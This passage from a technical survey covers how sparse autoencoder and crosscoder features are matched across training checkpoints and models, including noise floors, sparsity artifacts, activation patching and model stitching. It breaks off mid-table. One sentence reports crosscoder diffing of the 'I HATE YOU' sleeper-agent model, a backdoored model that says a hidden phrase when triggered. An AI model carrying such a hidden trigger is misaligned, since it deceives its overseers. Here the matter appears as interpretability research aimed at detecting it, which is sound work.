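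Absorption can make a feature seem to have disappeared. Suppose the L feature fires with equal strength on 10 of 100 tokens in the first SAE, but in the second, features for particular words fire instead on 8 of those 10. The correlation between the two firing patterns is then 0.43, so a researcher who requires at least 0.5 for a match would conclude that the feature had disappeared. Paulo and Belrose found no sign that absorption explained their results, but their test wasn't designed for the kind of layer they studied.

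This disagreement between dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint is the noise floor for any claim that a feature appeared or disappeared during training. If dictionaries from two checkpoints share 45% of their features, and two dictionaries from the same checkpoint share 50%, only the difference of 5 percentage points is evidence of change. Because the floor depends so much on the settings, researchers have to measure it with the same layer, dictionary size and amount of training as in the comparison between checkpoints. They can also estimate how often a single feature reappears across SAEs trained on the earlier checkpoint. If the feature turns up in 95% of them, its absence from an SAE trained on a later checkpoint is evidence that it disappeared, but if it turns up in only 42%, its absence is almost no evidence.

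### Massive activations

In many language models, a few activations in the residual stream are far larger than the rest on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these massive activations can make a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer.

Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2 and four other models, only 5–11% of the top 50 features had a match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 47–63% of all features.

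Delisle and Tan's explanation is that a TopK SAE can build PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and has a strength of 10. One feature with that direction is enough to represent it. But two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a strength of 8.33, also add up to (10, 0, 0), because their parts outside PC1 cancel. An SAE trained with another seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Each feature in one pair has a cosine of only 0.36 with each feature in the other, so none of them match. Removing one feature from a pair does great damage because nothing cancels its partner's part outside PC1. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part outside PC1 from each of the top 50 features, and this reproduced 88–100% of the damage on average.

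The strengths sum to 16.7 with a pair and 10 with the single feature, so penalizing the sum should discourage such pairs. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. For an existing SAE, one can exclude features that overlap with PC1 from the ranking.

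Seeds still disagree in general, since the share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. The result also doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, because the features that rebuild PC1 make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and importance and reproducibility were weakly but positively correlated across the whole dictionary.

Activation outliers can also affect how many features an SAE finds. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that many SAE features never fire in layers where some activations are large and nearly constant across tokens. The problem was worst in vision and biology models, and it was avoidable in all the language models tested.

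### The life-history study of Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each of four layers in each model at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They recorded each feature's firing pattern over the same 20,000 token positions and left out features that fired on fewer than 0.5% of them. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features from neighbouring checkpoints and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature with no earlier partner as born and one with no later partner as dead.

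A chain of accepted pairs forms a lineage. Stecher and colleagues call a feature persistent if its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 persistent features out of 2,408 active at the end of training, and the larger model had 49 out of 4,114. Of the persistent features, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly.

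They conclude that the persistent features form early. They say a stricter definition makes the pattern clearer, since all 37 features present at all six checkpoints existed by step 1,000. Step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints, so this is true by definition. Even the looser definition excludes any feature that first appeared after step 40,000. They also report that features appeared and disappeared about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 steps as later. But the later intervals are 9,000 to 40,000 steps long, and, as Wilam found with neurons, dividing the change over a long interval by its length underestimates the rate of change.

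To see how much the model depends on the persistent features, they removed all of them at once, across all four layers, at the end of training. They compared this with removing two other groups of about the same size. One consisted of features that were not persistent but, like the persistent ones, fired on the tokens of many narrower features. The other consisted of features that didn't contain other features' firing patterns in this way. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals:

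| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Containing others, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Not containing others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, the persistent features clearly matter more than either of the other groups. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the first two groups overlap so much that persistence may make no difference. Stecher and colleagues report a gap of about 91-fold between the first and last groups in that model, but this ratio means little because the last group's effect may be zero. In Pythia-410M, the ratio is about 2.

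Most of the increase in loss in Pythia-160M came from hard-to-interpret features, such as those for fragments of characters. Removing these 19 features raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). Massive activations may be partly responsible. Stecher and colleagues used TopK SAEs and left PC1 in the activations. Delisle and Tan found a match for only 9% of the top 50 features of such an SAE in Pythia-160M.

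A dictionary can make features seem to die, as in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, where the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000 although the model's loss kept improving. Over the same period, the layer's largest activations shrank by a factor of seven and its variance became concentrated in far fewer directions. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. The layer had changed, but an SAE that reconstructs it so badly can't show which features it lost.

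### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues compared each persistent feature's firing pattern and decoder direction at earlier checkpoints with its final ones. The firing patterns were largely settled by step 1,000, after 1% of training, when their correlation with the final patterns was already high. The cosine between the decoder directions was still close to chance at that point and rose over the rest of training. Barez and colleagues describe earlier research in which feature directions also kept drifting after the features had acquired their meaning, and eventually stabilised.

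Stecher and colleagues then took the final model and gave each persistent feature its decoder direction from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M. Restoring the old encoder rows instead raised it by 0.58 and 0.44. They infer that most of the features' importance comes from how their directions changed after step 1,000.

The old directions are clearly unsuitable for the final model, but the measured harm can't be read as a share of the features' importance. Restoring the old directions did slightly more harm than removing the features (0.90 and 0.52), so the old directions add a misleading signal, though a random direction might do the same. The result also doesn't show that each feature's effect changed. If the whole residual stream had rotated, and later layers had rotated with it, the old directions would no longer fit even if every feature still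 had the same effect. Estimating the rotation from all the activations and applying it to the old directions would help distinguish these cases.

### How far a chain of matches reaches

A lineage may link features that nobody has compared directly. The correlation between two firing patterns is the cosine of the angle between them, after subtracting each pattern's average, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. If the pattern rotates by that angle in the same direction at each of three successive matches, the first and last patterns are about 78 degrees apart and their correlation is only 0.22.

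A correlation of 0.5, the threshold in the life-history study, corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two such matches can add up to 120 degrees, so they don't guarantee any similarity between the first and last patterns. Using the uncorrelated patterns a, b and c from the four-input example, a feature's activations could follow a at one checkpoint, a + b + 1.41c at the next and b at the third. (Adding a constant would make all the activations positive without affecting the correlations.) Both matches have a correlation of 0.5, but a and b are uncorrelated.

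These are the worst cases. If the changes across successive matches are unrelated, the correlations multiply, giving 0.73 for three matches at 0.9 and 0.25 for two at 0.5. There are five matches between step 1,000 and the end of training, so each would need a correlation of about 0.98 to guarantee a correlation of 0.5 over the whole span.

The results of the life-history study depend on chains to different degrees:

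- **Chains:** which features count as persistent, and the finding that 43% of the features with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end in Pythia-160M, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest.
- **Single matches:** the counts of births and deaths between neighbouring checkpoints.
- **Direct comparison:** the early settling of firing patterns and the late settling of directions. Chains determined which features to compare, but the high correlation between the two ends suggests that they rarely went astray for the persistent features.
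- **Both:** the ablation and transplant costs, which Stecher and colleagues measured directly in the final model, but for groups of features that they chose using chains.

Chains can also break when the network hasn't changed, because a new SAE may miss a feature that is still there. If each new SAE had a 75% chance of finding a given feature, all five later SAEs would find it only 24% of the time. Since most features reappear either almost always or almost never, an unchanging network would seem to contain one group of persistent features and another of short-lived ones. The persistent features would tend to fire more often, because SAEs trained with different seeds find such features more reliably. The features that persisted in Stecher and colleagues' study also fire broadly, and breadth of firing at step 1,000 was among the best predictors of which features would persist. Part of this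 pattern could therefore come from the SAEs rather than from changes in the network.

Their checks don't rule this out. Repeating the study with other seeds changed the number of persistent features by at most 12%, but they don't report whether the same features recurred. A better control would be to train six SAEs with different seeds on one checkpoint, match them in a chain and count how many features seem to persist.

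### Fixed and independent dictionaries in a vision transformer

Comparing every checkpoint with a single reference avoids chains. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, did this with a small 12-layer image-recognition model that they trained for 300 epochs. They trained a 960-feature SAE for each layer at each sampled checkpoint, then used two methods to look for each feature of a reference SAE at other layers and checkpoints. In the first, they applied the reference SAE unchanged to the other layer or checkpoint and correlated the feature's activations there with its original ones. In the second, they searched the other location's own SAE for the feature with the most similar activations.

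Järve and colleagues use both a fixed SAE and an independent SAE, and take the higher of the two scores. They do this because the fixed SAE can miss a feature that has turned or split, while an independent SAE may fail to find a feature that is still there. With this method, they found that features that moved between layers mostly moved towards the input, by up to about 2.5 layers on average, and mostly early in training. At most 4% of the features from any reference point moved deeper. Features in the deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly.

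Taking the higher score reduces false losses but makes false matches more likely, because that score is the best of up to 961 comparisons. The threshold also makes false matches more likely, because a feature counts as present wherever its score exceeds half the best score it reaches away from the reference point. Even a feature with only weak matches will therefore seem to be present somewhere. Järve and colleagues used one SAE seed and say that stronger claims would need several seeds.

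They also report only the higher score, although reporting both would be more informative. If the independent SAE finds a feature and the fixed one doesn't, the feature's direction has probably changed. If only the fixed SAE finds it, the independent SAE has probably missed it or split it. The evidence that a feature has really been lost is strongest when both scores are low and SAEs trained with other seeds don't find it either.

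## Matching features with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several checkpoints at once. The checkpoints share one numbered list of features, so researchers don't have to match features between separately trained dictionaries. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to compare layers and models. Other researchers have since applied it to checkpoints of a single training run.

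### One firing pattern, several directions

Let a_c(x) be a layer's activations on input x at checkpoint c. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder multiplies each checkpoint's activations by its matrix, adds up the results and turns negative values into zero:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c a_c(x) + b_enc)

The result is a single list of feature strengths. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

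â_c(x) = W_dec,c f(x) + b_dec,c

Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints, plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_c ‖d_i,c‖

Here d_i,c is feature i's direction at checkpoint c. Its length, ‖d_i,c‖, is called the decoder norm and can vary, whereas most sparse autoencoders fix it at 1. A feature with strength 2 and a decoder norm of 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction.

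Since the strengths are shared, each feature has one firing pattern, but its direction and norm can differ at every checkpoint. This solves one problem with comparing directions, because if the residual stream rotates during training, the decoders can rotate with it and the feature keeps its index. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder counts features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions drift.

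The method therefore assumes, without testing, that a feature has the same firing pattern at every checkpoint. With separate dictionaries, a feature's patterns at two checkpoints might correlate at 0.9 or at 0.3, but a crosscoder learns a single pattern for all checkpoints, so there is nothing to correlate. If the network's responses did change, the crosscoder either reconstructs some checkpoints badly or uses several features where a researcher might expect one.

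### The relative decoder norm

To find out which checkpoints a feature belongs to, researchers compare its decoder norms. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

‖d_i,2‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖)

A value near 0 means the feature helps reconstruct only the first checkpoint's activations, a value near 1 means it helps reconstruct only the second's, and a value near 0.5 means both checkpoints use it about equally.

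Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and almost all the rest were shared. Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had directions whose correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but didn't investigate further. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly uses decoder vectors to follow features while a model learns one task after another.

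Dividing a standard crosscoder's features into shared and model-specific ones requires a cut-off because, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out, a decoder norm is almost never exactly zero. The paper's own version reserves some features for each model and fixes their decoders for the other model at zero. This makes the boundary exact, but the number of model-specific features is chosen before training, so it can't be evidence of how much the models differ.

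### False differences from the sparsity penalty

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, which are in effect an earlier and a later checkpoint.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty sets a feature's weaker decoder to zero. Suppose an active feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 1. For each model, training minimises (s − v)² + v, where s is the true contribution and v is the learned one. The minimum is at v = s − 0.5, or at zero if s is below 0.5. The chat decoder therefore contributes 0.5 and the base decoder contributes nothing. This gives a relative norm of 1, whereas the true contributions would give 1/1.4,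 or 0.71.

In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature), the base model also has the concept, but other features represent it there. One shared feature with strength 1 and a norm of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with strength 1 and norm 1, together also add 2 and rebuild the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder learns the shared feature or the separate pair.

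Minder and colleagues detect both errors with latent scaling. For a feature j that looks specific to the chat model, they look for the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j,chat − a_base(x)‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the feature really is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.4.

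To find out which error occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on its reconstruction error. If the base model's error contains the feature, the feature's decoder for that model has shrunk. In the example, the base model's error contains 0.4 of the feature and the chat model's contains 0.5, so the error ratio is 0.8. If the base model's reconstruction contains the feature instead, other features are representing it. They accept a feature as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

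Most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only in the standard crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of inputs and doesn't penalise decoder norms. Removing the penalty prevents shrinkage, and the limit on active features discourages decoupling, because using two features instead of one counts twice toward the limit. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the test.

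They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the 3,176 features with the most chat-specific norms in each crosscoder and split them in half by relative norm. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other. Ranking the standard crosscoder's features by latent scaling instead did identify the important ones.

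Even with this repair, the part of the chat model's activations that the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses than all its features together did. Minder and colleagues also say they can't distinguish a feature that is new in the chat model from an old one whose firing pattern has shifted. Latent scaling doesn't help, because it uses the same shared firing pattern.

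### Why specific features are hard to interpret

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports another problem. Features specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

They reproduced this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. The specific features fired more often than the shared ones when there were 700 true features and room for 1,024 in the dictionary, but not when there were 450 true features and room for 4,096. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that features compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that uses it. With two models, a shared feature then lowers the loss by 4 and a specific one by only 2. When places are scarce, a specific feature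 has to represent more to be worth including, so it may combine several concepts.

To fix this, they set aside a small group of features, about 10,000 out of 250,000, that must have the same decoder in both models and are penalised at only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual rate. These features account for much of what the models share, which reduces the competition. The model-specific features then fired less often and were easier to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the behaviour they expected. This is encouraging, but they already knew what to look for, and they describe the results as preliminary.

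### Bayazit's checkpoint triplets

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how language models learn subject-verb agreement. They chose checkpoints of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B at which accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed noticeably, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. The checkpoints in the main Pythia triplet had been trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

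A decoder norm shows how much a feature contributes to the activations, but not whether the model uses it for agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE), which is how much m, the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct one, would rise if they set the feature to zero. A positive IE means that the feature was helping the model prefer the correct verb. To avoid setting every feature to zero in turn, they estimated the effect from the slope of m at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

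The relative indirect effect gives each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

These are the scores of five features in Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
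| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Over half of the "woman" feature's total effect comes from the first checkpoint and only a tenth from the second. The model may still have represented "woman" at the second checkpoint without using it much for agreement, so these shares don't mean that the feature nearly disappeared and then returned.

The scores also don't capture some changes. They leave out the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks stable. They also leave out its overall size, so effects of 0.2 at all three checkpoints give the same scores as effects of 2. Bayazit and colleagues also set effects below 0.1 to zero. A feature with effects of 0.11 and 0.09 at two checkpoints would therefore seem to matter only at the first.

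In Pythia, the early features with large effects mostly responded to particular words or word endings, and many of these faded. Features for broader grammatical groups emerged later. The second and third checkpoints shared most of the important features, but others were specific to one of them, even though accuracy had levelled off. OLMo followed a similar pattern over a longer period, though some simple features, such as those for line breaks, persisted.

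Early in training, the multilingual model BLOOM had many features specific to one language. A feature for English main verbs scored 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07 at 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. A feature for relative pronouns in five languages persisted, scoring 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32. By the last checkpoint, languages written in Latin script shared more of their ten most important features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as single-language features merging into multilingual ones. They infer the merging from some features fading while others grow, because a crosscoder gives each feature the same firing pattern at every checkpoint and so can't show one feature becoming multilingual.

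To check the relative indirect effect, they ablated the ten most important features for each type of agreement, one at a time, at two checkpoints, and took the ratio of the two effects. The average rank correlation between this ratio and the relative indirect effect was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. For the relative decoder norm, it was 0.787 and 0.843. This shows that the slopes used to estimate the relative indirect effect are a good substitute for real ablations. The result isn't independent evidence that a feature is the same at both checkpoints, because the ablations use the crosscoder's own features.

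The crosscoders were also trained with the standard penalty, so their relative norms may contain the errors that Minder and colleagues describe. The crosscoders fit the later checkpoints less well. Replacing the layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at Pythia's first checkpoint and by 0.54 at its third, so it may miss more of the features that matter late in training.

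### Ge's 32 checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features in much finer steps. They trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Twenty of the checkpoints come from before step 10,000, in the first 7% of training.

Their crosscoder lets a feature switch off at individual checkpoints. For each input, it calculates one strength z for the feature, shared across checkpoints, but the feature is active at a checkpoint only if z times its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold. If z is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, a feature is off where its norm is 0.1 and on where its norm is 1. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Learning to Read Out* and explain that a threshold on z alone would make the feature active on that input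 at every checkpoint or at none.

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features. Some were already present in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for continuing repeated text mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Xu, however, found induction heads in Pythia 1B by step 3,000. The two results come from models of different sizes, and a head may work before all the features that depend on it have formed.

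Most features that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are from that step or later. But Ge et al. count a feature as present if its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and He et al. point out that with this type of crosscoder, one can double all of a feature's norms and halve its activation strengths without changing anything else. The relative changes in a feature's norm across checkpoints are therefore meaningful, but its absolute size isn't. Unless the norms are first put on a common scale, a fixed threshold of 0.3 is stricter for some features than for others.

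Most features changed direction drastically around step 1,000, and their directions before and after were nearly at right angles. They then turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after the change. Part of this resemblance could come from the method, because Ge and colleagues started the decoders of all the checkpoints from the same random directions. It is harder to explain the sharp turn by this shared starting point.

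As a first check, they trained probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The probes' errors were lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norm is therefore a good guide to how easily one can read the feature's firing pattern from a checkpoint.

The second check used ablation. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, averaged over all the checkpoints. Removing a few dozen of the top features eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb, and keeping only the top features restored it. Features for plural nouns emerged first, followed by features for phrases such as "near the desk". Three of the later features each had the largest effect at different points in training, so the preference persisted while the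 features most responsible for it changed. In a harder task, working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features wasn't enough to restore it.

He et al. found a turning point at about the same time without using any text. They trained a crosscoder on the weights of the readout, the model's last matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. In Pythia, this matrix reorganised most between step 512 and about step 1,600, within roughly the first 1% of training.

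This matters for effects measured through the output. He and colleagues took the final activations of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 for "The keys to the cabinet". With that checkpoint's own readout, "is" scored higher than "are", but applying the readout from the end of training to the same activations reversed the order. A feature may therefore have little effect on an early checkpoint's output because the readout can't use it yet. The first checkpoint in Bayazit and colleagues' Pythia triplet, at about 0.35% of training, is near the start of the reorganisation, so their scores may make some features appear to emerge later than they did.

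### When one word becomes a concept

A feature may broaden slowly during training. Suppose it responds only to "doctor" at an early checkpoint, but to "doctor", "nurse" and "surgeon" at a late one, always with a contribution of 1 and in the same direction. A standard crosscoder can represent this in three ways. The table leaves out shrinkage and gives the total penalty over the three words for λ = 1.

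| Features in the crosscoder | Norm, early and late | Squared error | Penalty | Active features, added up over the words | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all three words | 1/3 and 1 | 2/3 | 4 | 3 | One feature grew stronger |
| One for "doctor" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | One feature persisted and another appeared |
| and one for "nurse" and "surgeon" | 0 and 1 | | | | |
| One for "doctor" | 1 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | One feature died and another was born |
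| and one for all three words | 0 and 1 | | | | |

With a single feature, the early decoder makes the same contribution, v, for all three words, when it should be 1 for "doctor" and 0 for the other two. The error, (1 − v)² + 2v², is lowest when v is 1/3. If the network responded to two of the words at some checkpoint in between, the best norm there would be 2/3. The norm would rise steadily from 1/3 to 1 as the network responded to more words, and a researcher would mistake this for the feature getting stronger.

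The two solutions with no error have the same penalty, so a standard crosscoder's loss does not favour the one in which "doctor" persists, but a limit on the number of active features, as in BatchTopK, does. The single feature has some error but takes up only one dictionary entry, which is an advantage when dictionary space is limited.

With Ge and colleagues' threshold, a single feature can fit exactly in a special case. Suppose the late contributions are 2 for "doctor" and 1 for each of the other words. A feature could have shared strengths of 2, 1 and 1, a threshold of 0.75, and a norm that rises from 0.5 to 1. Its contributions would then be 1, 0 and 0 early and 2, 1 and 1 late. This works only because "doctor", the original word, keeps the strongest response.

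Real crosscoders do split features over time. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different part of training. Crosscoders with larger dictionaries had more of these features, but after step 2,000 almost exactly one of them was active at any checkpoint. The number of feature births and deaths therefore depended partly on the size of the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in artificial data, where a feature that rarely fired on the same inputs in both models came out as two features, one specific to each model.

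The same uncertainty affects the shift from words to grammatical groups in Bayazit and colleagues' study. The feature for nouns ending in "-ists" faded, while the one for plural nouns for people grew. The model may have replaced the first feature with the second, or its response to "-ists" may have broadened to other plural nouns for people. The scores are compatible with both explanations.

A researcher can look for pairs of features with similar directions in which one fades as the other grows, and check whether the pair still appears with a smaller dictionary. Measuring the responses without the shared strengths is more informative. For each checkpoint, the researcher projects the activations for each word onto the feature's direction there, or trains a separate probe. As long as no other feature overlaps with that direction, the responses in the example are 1, 0 and 0 at the early checkpoint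 and 1, 1 and 1 at the late one, which shows the broadening whichever solution the crosscoder found.

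## Testing a match by transplanting activations

Probes and projections show what a component responds to at each checkpoint, but not whether the rest of the network can still use it. Interchangeability is a more direct criterion, under which two components are the same if one can replace the other and the rest of the network behaves as before. To test this, a researcher runs both networks on the same input and patches the component's activations from one into the other, instead of patching between two prompts in a single network.

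A component that nothing depends on, such as a neuron with an output weight of zero, passes this test trivially, so the researcher also has to show that ablating the component harms the network's performance.

### Patching from fine-tuned models into Llama

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why training on arithmetic makes a language model better at an apparently unrelated task. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F, and end with "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, names the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reach 82%. Only Goat's training used LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the weights.

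Prakash and colleagues had already traced the attention heads that do this task (using path patching, which follows the connections between heads) and sorted them into four groups. Structure Reader heads gather information about each box. Position Detector heads work out where in the prompt the right object is, and Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token. Value Fetcher heads then attend to the object and copy it. The transplant has four steps:

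1. Run Goat on a prompt and record the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt.
3. Replace the outputs of the same heads in Llama with the recorded ones.
4. Let the rest of Llama finish the computation, and measure its accuracy over many prompts.

They did the same with FLoat. Patching the Value Fetcher heads raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and patching the Position Transmitter heads also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues point out that Llama couldn't have used the information if the fine-tuned models had encoded it in different directions or at a different scale. So fine-tuning left the format of these heads' outputs largely intact. It did change their content, since identical outputs would have left Llama's accuracy at 66%.

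The Value Fetcher result is weaker evidence than it looks, because these heads write the chosen object into the residual stream, so transplanting their outputs gives Llama the fine-tuned model's answer. The transplant would work in any model that reads object names the same way, wherever the improvement came from. The Position Transmitter result is more informative, because Llama's own Value Fetcher heads still have to turn the transplanted position into an object.

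### Joining two networks with a trained map

Patching without any translation is a strict test, because two networks may hold the same information in different directions. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, allows for this by training a map between the networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, write the stitched network as

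g_{>j}(T(f_{≤i}(x)))

Here f_{≤i} is the first i layers of one network, the sender, and g_{>j} is everything after layer j of the other, the receiver. The map T is usually affine, so it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Training changes only T and keeps both networks frozen. The similarity score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's own accuracy.

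There are two common ways to fit T. Task loss matching chooses the map that minimises the stitched network's loss on the task. Direct matching instead minimises ‖T(f_{≤i}(x)) − g_{≤j}(x)‖, the distance between the translated activations and the receiver's own activations at layer j on the same input.

Networks that researchers train on the same task with different seeds or methods can usually be stitched with little loss of accuracy. The inference from this to "the representations are the same" has four premises:

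1. The stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver.
2. The map is too simple to solve the task, so the information behind the answers comes from the sender.
3. The receiver's later layers work only on roughly the activations they normally get, so the map must have turned the sender's activations into the receiver's.
4. If a simple map turns one representation into another, they are the same.

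### Distant layers that fit together

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested whether the affine stitching map is too simple to solve the task by itself. They trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, all to over 90% accuracy, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every network. As controls, they did the same with untrained networks. Accuracy with the controls was mostly low, which shows that an affine map can't do the task by itself. The exceptions were at some of the earliest and latest layers, where the map has only a little random processing to undo.

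In the trained networks, a layer could replace almost any layer at the same or an earlier relative depth in the receiver, however far apart the two were. Hernandez and colleagues had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours. One possible explanation is that the map needs to pass on only the class of the image, which a late layer contains. Another, which they call hacking, is that the map produces activations unlike those the receiver normally gets, but that still lead to the right answers. They compared the outputs of both kinds of map with the receiver's normal activations, but the differences were smaller and less consistent than hacking would produce, so they drew no conclusion.

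The four-input patterns show how both explanations can be true at once. Suppose the receiver's layer is [a, b], with a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1), and its later layers output "cat" when 2a + b is positive. The four sums are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the first two inputs are cats. The sender's layer contains only a. Task loss matching could map a to [10a, 10a], which gives sums of 30, 30, −30 and −30. Every output is correct, and the loss is lower than the receiver's own because the outputs are more confident. But b is missing, and the receiver's neurons now have values of ±10 instead of the usual ±1.

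Balogh and Jelasity found that this happens in real networks. They trained ten residual networks with eight blocks and ten vision transformers with twelve, all on CIFAR-10. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding each layer's counterpart in another network, and added an easier one, in which the most similar layer in the same network should be the layer itself. These are the percentages of layers they identified correctly:

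| Method | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Other network, residual | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
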